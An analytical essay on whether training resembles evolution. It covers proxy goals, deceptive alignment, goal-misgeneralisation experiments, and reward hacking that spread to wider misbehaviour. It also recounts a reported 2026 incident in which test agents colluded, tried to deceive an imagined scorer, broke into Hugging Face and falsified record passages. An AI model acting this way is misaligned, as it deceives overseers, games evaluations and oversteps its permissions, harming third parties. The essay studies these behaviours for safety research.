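A comment on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* restates the argument without mentioning biology. Adjusting a large system until its loss is low does not reveal how it achieves that loss, so nobody can confidently predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations without studying it further. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether the system's goal is good. Predicting a bad goal also requires believing that the easiest goal for training to produce is usually wrong, and most objections to the comparison with evolution are reasons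 to doubt that.

### Learning within a lifetime

Evolution shaped a genome that builds a learning brain, whereas training directly sets the parameters of the network that will do the work. For example, people like ice cream because they have eaten it and enjoyed it, not because their genes describe ice cream. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that the real counterpart of evolution would be trying to give an AI system a goal purely by choosing the network's layout and the training settings. Nobody does this, so evolution's failure to instil an abstract goal is very weak evidence that training will fail to do so.

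Hubinger and colleagues accept part of this. Gradient descent doesn't have to specify a goal through a small genome, so it lacks one of evolution's reasons for relying on proxies. But proxies still have the advantage of sparing a system unnecessary reasoning.

If training resembles learning within a lifetime, then the rewards built into the brain correspond to the rewards developers choose, and an adult's values correspond to the finished model's goals. Some critics prefer this comparison because brains and neural networks both learn by prediction and reward. One reply to them is a thought experiment about a designer who wanted early humans to have many descendants. She gave them pain so they would avoid injury, a taste for sugar so they would get enough energy, and curiosity so they would explore the savannah. Her choices were sensible, but the descendants of those humans drink cola, explore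 imaginary landscapes in video games and take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them.

The designer would be surprised mostly because she had chosen the wrong rewards. She wanted people to have descendants but rewarded them for eating sugar, so they learned to like sugar. That is a flawed training objective. The appetite drugs are different, because people who take them are acting against one of their built-in rewards. Learning within a lifetime therefore gives developers a reason to choose rewards carefully, but it is weaker evidence that a model will end up with goals unlike the ones they rewarded.

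### Breeding instead of natural selection

Developers choose the examples and the rewards, much as a breeder chooses which animals will mate. For this reason, Paul Christiano considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy for training and breeding a better one. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully and continuously, he finds it plausible that it would fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

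The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* makes a similar argument about dogs. If people bred dogs for intelligence as well as loyalty, she would expect the dogs to stay roughly loyal even as they became cleverer than humans. One difficulty is that a dog can feel affection for its owner without caring what its owner wants, so extremely capable dogs might decide to create new owners for themselves who were more devoted than any human.

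After Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025, a critic asked why its chapter on training did not answer Christiano. A staff member at their institute replied, but stressed that neither of them had approved the reply. Tigers hunt by stealth but are bright orange, because prey such as deer can hardly tell orange from green. Selection hid tigers from their prey but left them conspicuous to anyone with human colour vision. In the staff member's view, developers similarly control only the features they know how to test, and the others may turn out very strange. Breeders at least start with an animal whose basic character they know, whereas a network starts from random numbers.

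Breeding can also go wrong. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* mentions breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop and got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate larvae instead of insects that bred less. But these animals did what the breeders had selected for. The fault was in the criterion, since the breeders wanted productive coops but measured individual hens. The tiger's coat is closer to the argument about proxy goals because it concerns a feature that selection never tested.

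Even so, the untested parts of a network are more likely to take some forms than others. Far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, which is a leading explanation of why networks cope with examples they have never seen. Developers can also supply billions of examples, while a breeder gets a few litters a year. Optimists add that nobody could breed an animal that speaks perfect English, as language models do.

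Whether training produces the intended goal then depends on whether the simplest function that fits the examples is the intended one. Sometimes it is. Researchers trained a network on modular arithmetic (addition in which the numbers wrap round, as on a clock), examined its inner workings and found that it had learned a genuine method of adding. But when the doors in the training examples are red, "go to red things" may be easier to learn than "go to doors". Breeding is a better comparison than natural selection for how much developers control, but the comparison can't show which of these cases a new system will resemble.

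### Concepts that a model already has

A language model can accurately define inclusive fitness, a concept no genome could encode. It can also explain what honesty is and what its developers want from it, and it learns most of this in pretraining. Later training may only need to connect a concept the model already has to its choices, which could make the intended goal one of the easiest to reach. Training seems to have made this connection in chatbots that notice a user's delusion and gently question it, although other chatbots have encouraged delusions.

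However, a model also has a concept of what raters like. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that "do what is really helpful" and "do what makes people say you are helpful" fit the training data equally well. They argue that models have in practice learned to aim at approval, citing chatbots that flatter their users. Flattery alone does not show that a model has a proxy goal, because raters may have given flattering answers higher scores. In that case, the training objective was flawed and the model did what the objective rewarded. If a model kept flattering people in conversations where the raters would have marked it down, that would be evidence of a proxy goal. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the raters would have scored the flattering answers.

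An agent can also understand its training objective without sharing it. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent in a grid whose training objective is to reach one corner, A, but whose own goal is to reach another corner, B, as often as possible. The agent will make five runs. If it fails to go to A in either of the first two, its developers will then change its goal. Going to B on the first run would therefore let it reach B only once, whereas going to A twice would let it avoid correction and reach B in the remaining three runs.

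"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this deceptive alignment. It requires an agent that has a goal extending beyond the next correction, knows what its training rewards, and expects the corrections to stop. The paper's example is hypothetical, and its agent knows all the rules. But a language model may also know what its training rewards, and the knowledge that makes the intended goal easier to learn also makes this kind of deception easier. A model with the right concepts therefore avoids an obstacle that evolution faced, but it still may not act on them.

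### Agents in video games

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects to relying on analogies at all now that people can study AI systems directly. Someone predicting the casualties of a future war might reasonably look at past wars, but once the war has begun, almost any report from it is better evidence than the average of past wars. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* answers that developers have optimised current models to seem good, and that early humans would also have seemed to be maximising fitness well. This possibility is a reason to test models in situations where an intended goal and a proxy lead to different behaviour, as researchers have done for several years.

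Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal there. They also explain how it differs from a flawed reward. If the reward is flawed, a system that misbehaves still scores well on it. If the goal has misgeneralised, the system scores badly on the reward it was trained on. They trained agents to play simple video games and then changed one feature of each game:

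| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | A coin at the right-hand end of every level | A coin at a random place | Ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese at a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with shapes | A yellow line at a random place | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
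| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun, the agent earned 10 points for the coin and none for anything else, so the reward matched the intended goal. The agent avoided enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before but scored badly. By the test above, it had learned a proxy goal, as had the agent that went to the corner in the maze with cheese. The maze with shapes is harder to classify because nothing in the training showed whether colour or shape mattered. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the developers meant the agent to look for lines.

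The keys are the closest parallel to human appetites. They were useful only for opening chests, but they were easier to get than the reward, and the agent could do well in training by collecting every key it saw. In the test, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Often this only wasted time, but occasionally the agent spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys shown in its on-screen inventory and left the remaining chests unopened.

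An agent that heads for the wrong place may be pursuing a proxy or may just be confused. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues compared how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if its moves were arbitrary. In a simple grid, the calculated probability of being goal-directed was more than 99.9% for an agent that reliably went to the goal's old location, and about 7% for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck elsewhere. They note that this calculation soon becomes impractical for larger systems.

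Even the small CoinRun agent did not have a single goal. Its critic estimated how much reward to expect, and its actor chose the moves. The critic gave its highest estimates at the wall that ends each level, whether or not a coin was in view. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor kept going right, through the wall, in all 114 runs that reached it, so it had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall that the critic valued. The experiments don't show that either part made plans, which is the possibility that most worried Hubinger and colleagues.

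In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents far more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and then spread the coins over the last fifth of each training level. The agent trained this way collected coins anywhere in a level, including places where it had never seen one. In the maze with cheese, by contrast, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

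*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised to the intended goal without changes to the training levels. The paper's standard agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. The successful agent used a method for extending learned concepts to new cases and continued learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no information about reward. Because it needed experience of these new levels, the result does not show that an agent would behave well when it first encounters them.

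These successes suggest that developers can often get the goal they want when they know which two things to separate in training. They knew that the coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the level, but nobody has a complete list of the things that consistently occurred together in a language model's training.

### Models trained to exploit coding tests

Language models can learn to pass an automatic test without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that models which learned to do this in the company's own training environments then behaved badly in unrelated tests. Outsiders could not check the result on the same models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. They used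 four openly available models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS.

The models trained on difficult programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. For example, a program could quit before the tests ran and still count as passing. Some models received instructions that described the loopholes and prohibited their use. Others first trained on about 70,000 artificial articles and papers describing the loopholes, then received no hints. A passing program earned four times as much reward as correctly formatted reasoning. For comparison, other copies went through the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed.

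Golechha and colleagues then gave the models six tests of misbehaviour in other situations. The table shows the worst runs among the models that read about the loopholes in their instructions, and all the successful reward hackers among those that had trained on the articles:

| Source of knowledge | Model | Average misbehaviour over six tests | Highest rate on one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Olmo, 7 billion | 4.3% | 18% |
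| Instructions | GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 4.1% | 18% |
| Instructions | Olmo, 32 billion | 6.4% | 27% |
| Articles | Olmo, 7 billion (two runs) | 12.8% and 10.0% | 65% and 39% |
| Articles | Olmo, 32 billion (two runs) | 6.3% and 5.7% | 25% and 15% |

These figures are less dramatic when set against the comparison copies. The increase was clear for the larger Olmo model trained on the articles, but less certain for the smaller one, because the copy trained without loopholes had also got slightly worse. Much of the increase came from a single test, "Frame Colleague". Neither GPT-OSS model learned to exploit the loopholes after training on the articles alone. A further set of runs accidentally combined the articles with the instructions. All the models in those runs learned to exploit the loopholes, but the largest GPT-OSS model then misbehaved significantly less than before.

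The reward hacking itself shows a flawed training objective. The developers wanted working programs, but they rewarded the models for passing tests, and the models passed them. This can't explain the misbehaviour elsewhere, because no reward was available for it. Something the models learned from the loopholes carried over to situations unrelated to code. It might be a proxy goal, such as getting approval by any means. But the models that read the instructions were rewarded for disobeying them, so they may instead have learned a general disregard for instructions. We can't tell from the misbehaviour rates which explanation is right.

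Narrow training can have broad effects even without a reward. After training on the articles, which described how to exploit tests, the larger models in both families misbehaved more, even before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect. The result shows that unwanted behaviour can spread from one subject to others. But because this training didn't reward the models for exploiting tests, the result doesn't distinguish a flawed objective from a proxy goal.

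Golechha and colleagues also found that two models with similar scores can differ in how they reason. When the largest Olmo model was trained with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour, it exploited the loopholes but more often wrote its reasoning as though it were honestly solving the problem. Without the penalty, it discussed the loopholes openly and misbehaved more in other tests. A model's written reasoning is therefore imperfect evidence of its goals.

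### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research learned during six days at OpenAI. Both organisations study the risks of AI. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known weaknesses in software. To pass, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof that it has broken in.

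Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks. Although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify them for getting the data in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had included no such check, so the agents could already have cheated successfully.

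Much of their later effort went into deceiving this imagined check. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the scorer worked, more than stealing the answers. Agents took part although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small.

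An obvious explanation is a flawed training objective. If earlier training had rewarded passing scores however the agents got them, then agents that did whatever raised their scores were doing what training had rewarded. Alternatively, training might have rewarded honest work, and the agents might have learned to pursue high scores as a proxy, which matched honest work until they met tasks that no honest work could solve. The agents' behaviour in July fits both explanations. Not every agent was simply pursuing its own score, since some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

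The investigation could not settle this question, because incidents during the models' training were outside its scope. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. They studied only agents that had used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so the findings don't show how often an agent with an impossible task gave up. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. That would require access to the models' training rewards as well as to records of their later behaviour.

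## How far ahead selection and training can look

An optimisation process has foresight if it favours a change for benefits that come only after later changes. Natural selection has no foresight, and gradient descent has only as much as developers build into the objective. Both processes can still produce agents that accept a loss now for a later gain. People do this, and so did some trained agents in the Hugging Face incident.

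### Benefits that come too late

Suppose a mutation lowers its carriers' fitness by 1% now but will double their number of young when the climate changes in 100 generations. The later benefit has no effect on how many young today's carriers leave, so the ratio of carriers to non-carriers falls by 1% each generation, reaching 37% of its starting value by the time the climate changes. A new mutation starts in a single animal, and this one would have only about a 1% chance of lasting 100 generations by luck, compared with about 2% if it were harmless.

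Selection can favour behaviour whose benefit is delayed. A squirrel buries nuts in autumn and eats them in winter, and a mother's care helps to spread her genes because her young carry them. Selection could favour these habits because they had already benefited earlier squirrels and mothers many times, but it cannot favour a variant for a benefit that no ancestor has yet received.

### Crossing a fitness valley

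Sometimes the only route to a better design goes through a worse one, and biologists call this dip in fitness a fitness valley. In a hypothetical asexual microbe, two mutations together raise fitness by 5%. The first alone lowers fitness by 2%, and the second alone is lethal. Each occurs in one birth in 100,000.

In a population of one million, the first mutation arises about ten times per generation. Selection removes about 2% of its carriers per generation, so around 500 are alive at any time. About once in 200 generations, one of their offspring gets the second mutation as well. A double mutant's line has roughly a one in ten chance of escaping early extinction, so the population crosses the valley after about 2,000 generations on average. Larger populations cross much sooner:

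| Population | Carriers of the first mutation alone | Average wait for a lasting line of double mutants |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 200,000 generations |
| 1 million | 500 | 2,000 generations |
| 100 million | 50,000 | 20 generations |

Very small populations can also cross a valley through drift, which can spread the harmful first mutation to everyone. In a population of ten, that mutation has about an 8% chance of spreading that far, compared with 10% for a harmless one. In a population of 1,000, the chance is practically zero. Sewall Wright thought that a species divided into many small groups might often cross valleys this way, but biologists disagree about how often it happens.

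Sex can make it harder for a population to evolve a beneficial combination of two mutations. If an animal with both mutations mates with one that has neither, and the genes are inherited independently, only a quarter of the young get both. In a stable population each parent has two surviving young on average, so a double mutant with a 5% advantage has about 2 × 1.05 × ¼ = 0.53 surviving young with both mutations. Because this is less than one, the combination becomes rarer even though the animals that carry it are the fittest in the population.

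A valley can also disappear. The environment may change so that the first mutation does no harm, or an accidental duplication may give the animal a spare copy of a gene, and the spare can then change while the original keeps working. In all these cases, the population gets across without selection favouring the first step for the sake of the second.

### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, came to believe it could not explain the human brain. Hunter-gatherers had brains as large as those of European philosophers, yet he thought their way of life required little more intelligence than an ape's. He argued that selection could not have produced a brain capable of mathematics before anyone did mathematics. Around 1870 he concluded that some higher intelligence must have guided human evolution.

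Wallace was right that selection does not prepare organs for future use, and the brain's high energy use strengthens his argument. The brain is 2% of an adult's body mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and about 60% in a newborn (Bostrom and Sandberg 2008, *The Wisdom of Nature*). Selection would have shrunk an organ that needs this much energy if people had not been using it.

He underestimated the mental demands of hunting and gathering. To live in the Kalahari desert, the !Kung have to know which plants are edible and where to find them in each season, and how to find water, track game and make arrow poison. In *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, Boyd and Richerson (1996) add that people with the same kind of brain learn the very different skills needed on Arctic ice or in the forests of Paraguay. Other researchers have emphasised the demands of living in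 large social groups. Any of these demands could have made the benefits of a large brain outweigh its disadvantages at the time.

People read and do mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so selection can't have built a brain system for it from scratch. Biologists call a trait exapted when it serves a purpose other than the one it evolved for. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm or attracted mates before any dinosaurs flew. An ability can therefore become far more useful than it was when it evolved, although its later uses played no part in its origin.

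### Why cumulative culture is rare

Mathematics also depends on cumulative culture, which is knowledge passed on and improved over generations until no one could have invented it alone. Many animals learn from one another without accumulating knowledge. Young rats come to like foods they smell on other rats' fur, and a young monkey that follows its mother finds the same fruit, but each animal learns the behaviour largely for itself. Boyd and Richerson imagine early humans who learned to strike useful flakes from stones just because they spent time where others did so. If one of them found a better technique, it would be lost when that person died, because nobody learned by copying the movements.

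Culture accumulates when learners can copy a new skill by watching, but such copying probably requires special mental abilities. Capuchin monkeys are clever, use tools and live in groups, yet they did not seem to imitate in laboratory tests. Boyd and Richerson therefore asked when selection would favour the ability to imitate despite its disadvantages for survival or reproduction.

In their first model, a skill raises fitness by D. An animal that tries to learn it alone succeeds with probability δ and pays a cost C_I. An imitator watches *n* randomly chosen adults from the previous generation. If any of them has the skill, the imitator learns it at a cost C_S, and otherwise it tries alone. Being able to imitate costs K whether or not it helps. In each generation there is a probability γ that the environment changes and the old skill becomes useless. Rare imitators increase if

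(1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ)(1 − γ)(D(1 − δ) + C_I − C_S) > K

The first factor is the chance that at least one of the *n* adults has the skill, when nearly all adults have had to learn alone. The second is the chance that the skill still works. The third is what the imitator gains by copying the skill instead of trying to learn it alone.

Once nearly everyone imitates, the skill can build up over generations. For *n* = 1, the benefit of imitating is then the left-hand side above divided by γ + (1 − γ)δ. This makes a large difference when the skill is hard to learn and the environment rarely changes. Suppose δ is 5%, γ is 1%, the skill raises fitness by 20%, and learning costs the same either way:

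| | Imitators rare | Imitators common |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who have the skill, on average | 5% | 84% |
| Gain in fitness from being able to imitate | 0.9% | 15.8% |

If the ability to imitate lowers fitness by 5% before counting its benefits, a population of imitators will keep it, but a lone imitator will do worse than its neighbours. This is because there is little worth copying until many others can copy too. Even if a single mutation might supply the whole ability, this is a fitness valley, because the mutation is useful only when the rest of the population changes.

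In the second model, a skill can improve in small steps over many generations. Each animal moves a fraction *a* of the way from its starting behaviour to the best behaviour for its environment. If H is the fitness that animals lose, on average, because their innate behaviour does not suit a changed environment, rare imitators increase only if

(1 − γ)aH > C

where C is the cost of relying on imitation. With *a* at 5%, a rare imitator can gain at most about a twentieth of H, since that is all its models have learned. A population of imitators has the improvements of many generations to copy. Provided that it learns faster than the environment changes, imitation persists even if it costs a substantial fraction of the total improvement.

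Boyd and Richerson suggest that the ability to imitate first evolved as a side effect. To copy a useful action, an observer may have to understand what the other animal is trying to do. This understanding could already have been useful for predicting how companions would behave, and selection could later have improved it for imitation.

The barrier depends on several assumptions. An imitator that watches ten adults instead of one has a 40% chance of seeing the skill in the example above, and its gain when rare rises to 7.5%, which outweighs a 5% disadvantage from imitating. The model also assumes that imitators watch random adults, whereas many young animals mostly watch their mothers. If imitators did the same, a family of them could accumulate skill even among neighbours who did not imitate. In the example, the benefit of imitating would begin to outweigh the disadvantage after about six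 generations without a change in the environment. The family would still have to survive those generations at a disadvantage, but this is a much lower barrier than waiting for the whole population to change.

*The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) presents a later model that leads to a similar conclusion about rarity. In it, accurate copying may need conditions that are stricter or harder to meet than those for loose copying. A separate obstacle is that sharing knowledge can help others more than it helps the sharer. Paul Christiano uses selection's inability to look ahead to argue that AI progress will be smoother than human evolution was.

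### How accurately skills are copied

Suppose one person invents a skill and teaches it to one pupil, who teaches another, and so on. If each pupil learns it correctly with probability *p*, an average of 1/(1 − *p*) people will ever have the skill, including the inventor. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles this average from 10 to 20. Raising *p* from 50% to 55% only increases it from 2 to about 2.2. The same improvement in copying therefore helps a species more if it already copies well.

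The longer a skill lasts, the more time people have to improve it or combine it with others. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) tests this with a simulation. A group starts with two simple skills from a possible ten. At each of 5,000 events it invents another simple skill, combines two it has, modifies one or loses one. The least useful skills are the most likely to disappear. A lower rate of loss represents more accurate copying, which is not itself simulated.

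At loss rates above 0.5, the group sometimes had no culture. Complex skills began to accumulate at 0.5, and their number and complexity jumped when the rate fell to 0.4. The loss rate accounted for 75% of the variation in an overall measure of cumulative culture, compared with 30% for the rate of combination and about 10% for modification. The rate of new inventions had no significant effect.

This threshold follows partly from the set-up. The probabilities of the four events add up to one, so when the loss rate is above 0.5, skills disappear more often than they appear. But the loss rate still had the strongest effect when Lewis and Laland varied each rate independently. They also say nobody has measured how accurately different species copy. So we don't know whether early humans went from 90% to 95%, or whether chimpanzees are below any threshold.

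Real teaching also usually happens in many chains rather than one. If everyone who has a skill teaches two people, and each learns it correctly 90% of the time, the number of skilled people grows and there is only about a 1% chance that the skill will ever die out. Doubling the length of a single chain matters much less when there are many. Cumulative culture also requires more than accurate copying, since somebody has to make the improvements. According to *Beyond social learning* (2021), it depends just as critically on flexible thinking.

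The chain also shows how much accurate copying benefits a group, rather than a single accurate learner. What a group can achieve can therefore increase sharply even when selection on the individuals in it is weak.

### How learning can guide selection

Learning can also help selection find designs it would otherwise miss. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that abilities animals acquire by learning could later become innate, even though learning does not change the genes they pass on. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed how this could work in a deliberately extreme simulation.

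Each organism has 20 genes, each controlling one possible connection in its brain. A gene can require its connection, forbid it, or leave it for the organism to set by learning. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations of connections is useful, and getting 19 connections right is no better than getting none right, so there are no partial improvements for selection to favour.

*How to Shift Bias* reports that the simulation had 1,000 organisms, each allowed 1,000 random guesses at its switches. At the start, half of all genes were switches, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. An organism with one wrong gene can never succeed, and on average only about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes. But an organism with ten right genes and ten switches has 1,024 combinations to try and a 62% chance of finding the useful one. An organism with more right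 genes will usually succeed sooner and leave more young.

Learning thus lets selection move gradually towards a fitness peak that would otherwise be isolated. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, explains that learning gives value to part of a set of genes that would otherwise be useless until complete. After 50 generations, average fitness in the simulation had risen to about 11.6, on a scale from 1 for never succeeding to a maximum of 20.

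In the simulations without learning, no population solved the problem. Fifty generations of 1,000 organisms can test at most 50,000 of the million combinations. Even if an organism had the right combination, sexual reproduction would usually break it up. If each of its partner's genes has a one-half chance of being right, only about 0.3% of their young inherit all 20 right genes.

The organisms ended up with a solution that was only partly innate. An organism with two switches left to learn has only four combinations to try, so fixing the last few genes brings hardly any advantage. An animal may therefore keep learning things that its genes could have specified.

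Learning can guide selection in the simulation only if an organism can already recognise success when it happens on the right combination. Hinton and Nowlan also say the effect matters only where the search would be hard for selection without learning, and nobody knows how often that is true in nature. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) accepts that they showed how the effect could happen, but argues that it need not happen even in their scenario.

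This requires no foresight, because the useful combination stays the same throughout and organisms that find it benefit within their own lives. If the next generation needed a different combination, the genes that had become fixed would be a handicap.

### Bacteria that evolved to adapt faster

Selection can also change how readily a population adapts. In 2025, Barnett, Meister and Rainey reported an experiment of this kind in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*. They grew bacteria in still liquid, where one type makes cellulose and forms a mat at the surface, and another type makes none. Lineages had to evolve back and forth between the two. In each round, the researchers started a new culture from a single cell's descendants and checked whether mutation had produced the other type in time. If it had not, they replaced the lineage with a copy of one that had succeeded.

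The experiment had four sets of eight lineages. One set died out. In two others, mutations disabled DNA repair and raised mutation rates throughout the genome by a factor of about 300 or more. In the fourth, a lineage evolved a much more specific mechanism, after mutations in dozens of genes.

When a cell copies its DNA, it sometimes duplicates a sequence of seven letters near the start of a gene that controls cellulose. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters scramble the rest of the gene and disable it, and disabling it switches cellulose production on. Losing the extra copy restores the gene and switches production off. Repeated sequences are also more prone to copying errors, so one duplication makes the next change more likely. With five extra copies, the rate of this kind of mutation in the gene was about 10,000 times as high as in the ancestor, while the mutation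 rate elsewhere stayed normal. After lineages began switching cellulose production this way, the share that failed in each round fell from 26% to 10%.

Barnett and colleagues then made the test harder by using smaller populations and allowing only 24 hours per round. Lineages that switched by losing their extra copy all died out in the next round. Those that switched by gaining copies survived and ended with an average of eight extra copies.

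The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, where the researchers worked, announced the result in *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics* as a challenge to the view that evolution has no foresight. The paper is more careful, calling selection blind and attributing the apparent foresight to repeated encounters with the same conditions. The lineages had faced the same two demands dozens of times, and the researchers had removed those that adapted too slowly, so the remaining bacteria were ready for another switch like the earlier ones.

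Lineages that switched early in a round had time left to adapt in other ways, a benefit the researchers had not selected for. In the six-day rounds, 21% of the switches that used the repeated sequence came with additional mutations, compared with 6% of the others, and at least some of these mutations were beneficial. Faster switching may therefore help with new problems too, but it was not directed at any of them. Barnett and colleagues describe their conditions as contrived, and they expect similar selection mainly in disease-causing bacteria, which must keep changing to escape their hosts' immune systems.

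### What a gradient step can take into account

A gradient step has the same limit as selection because it uses only the slopes of the loss at the current parameter values, which describe the effects of small changes. Suppose a network's output is *a* × *b*, the correct answer is 1, and both parameters are 0. Changing either parameter alone leaves the output at 0, so both slopes are zero and training cannot start, even though setting both to 1 would solve the problem. The two parameters are like a pair of mutations that are useful only together.

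Real networks start from small random numbers, so this exact trap is unlikely. If *a* and *b* both start at 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the loss falls from 0.98 to 0.88 after five steps, 0.49 after ten and 0.05 after 15. Progress speeds up because each parameter becomes more useful as the other grows. Each step was taken only because it reduced the loss straight away, and the faster progress later was a side effect.

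Large networks also seem to get stuck less easily than this example suggests. Training gets trapped at a point only if no direction lowers the loss, and a network with billions of parameters has very many directions. Random batches and momentum can also carry training over small rises in the loss. But the gradient still contains no information about a better design on the far side of a large rise.

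**Reward over many steps.** Reinforcement learning can take later results into account because they count towards the score. Developers often discount future reward, for instance multiplying it by 0.99 for each step of delay. A reward 100 steps away then counts for about 37% of its full value (0.99¹⁰⁰). An agent trained this way can learn to give up 1 point now for 3 points in 100 steps, because the later reward is worth about 1.1 points. With a multiplier of 0.9, the later reward would be worth less than 0.0001 points, and the agent would learn to take the 1 point now. Developers of language models often don't discount, since the model usually gets its score at the end of an answer.

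This kind of looking ahead normally stops at the end of the episode, which is a single game or task. It also depends on attempts the agent has already made. If a reward requires 20 correct yes-or-no choices and the agent chooses at random, only about one attempt in a million will succeed. Until one does, the scores don't show which choices were right. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms that could not learn faced the same problem.

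**Performance after another update.** In meta-learning, developers train a network to learn new tasks quickly. One method minimises

L(θ − α∇L(θ))

instead of L(θ). The expression in brackets is what the parameters will be after one more gradient step with learning rate α, so the method favours parameters that are a good starting point for learning.

Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and will face one of two tasks with equal probability. The loss is *w*² on the first and 4(*w* − 1)² on the second, and the model may take one step with a learning rate of 0.1 on whichever task it gets. Ordinary training minimises the average loss before the step, and meta-learning minimises the average loss after it:

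| Method | Chosen value of *w* | Average loss before the extra step | Average loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Meta-learning | 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.06 |

Meta-learning produces a starting point with a much higher initial loss. The second task has a steeper slope, so one step corrects most of its error, which makes it better to start closer to the answer for the first task. Natural selection could favour such a starting point only if the learning took place within an animal's life or if lineages that adapted badly kept dying out, as in the bacterial experiment.

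The method takes a future update into account because the developers put that update into the objective. Training still follows the local slope of that objective. It prepares the model for as many further steps as the developers included, on tasks like the ones they chose. A network trained to learn to recognise new animals from a few photographs may be no better prepared to learn chess.

### Skills that pretraining builds in advance

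To predict text well, a language model has to learn grammar, facts, some arithmetic and how people write computer programs. Pretraining produces these abilities because each one reduces the loss on text, and developers later put them to new uses when they make the model an assistant. Someone who saw only the assistant might wrongly think that pretraining had anticipated its work, much as Wallace thought that something had prepared the human brain for mathematics.

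The early abilities make later training far easier. If pretraining has taught a model to get each of the 20 choices in the earlier example right 80% of the time, the model will get all 20 right in about one attempt in 87, instead of one in a million, so reinforcement learning has successes to reinforce. Pretraining gives credit for partial knowledge, much as learning does in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

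However, a skill's usefulness in the next stage of training has no effect on gradient descent during pretraining. If a skill would be useful to an assistant but does not help to predict the text, pretraining does not reinforce it. The developers have to notice that the skill is missing and add suitable data or a later stage of training.

### What developers' planning adds

Developers can deliberately cross a valley by continuing to work on a new design that at first does worse than the old one, because they have a reason to expect it to improve. They can also pay for months of pretraining before they have anything to sell. In a population of microbes, a variant that did worse than its competitors at first would usually disappear.

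Bostrom and Sandberg, writing about human enhancement, give other reasons why people can sometimes improve on selection. People may have tools that selection lacked, want something other than reproductive success, or live in conditions where an old trade-off no longer applies. For instance, a brain that used more energy might have been a disadvantage to our ancestors when food was scarce, but it might benefit people who have plenty to eat. Bostrom and Sandberg recommend asking why humans have not already evolved a proposed change. The change is more likely to help if there is a good answer, such as past food scarcity. Selection's failure to produce something is therefore weak evidence that engineers would find it difficult, unless the same obstacle applies to them.

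Planning is limited by the accuracy of the planners' predictions, though. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives the example of neural networks, which many AI researchers dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of simple networks, in 1969. Researchers neglected the technology for so long because they expected too little from it, not because anything about it forced them to.

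Because gradient descent does most of the detailed design, developers may also struggle to see which missing ability matters most. Even if they identify it, they may have no good way to measure it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* suggests they might then train for whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader skills follow. In that case, an ability could grow for a long time as a side effect before anyone learned what it could do.

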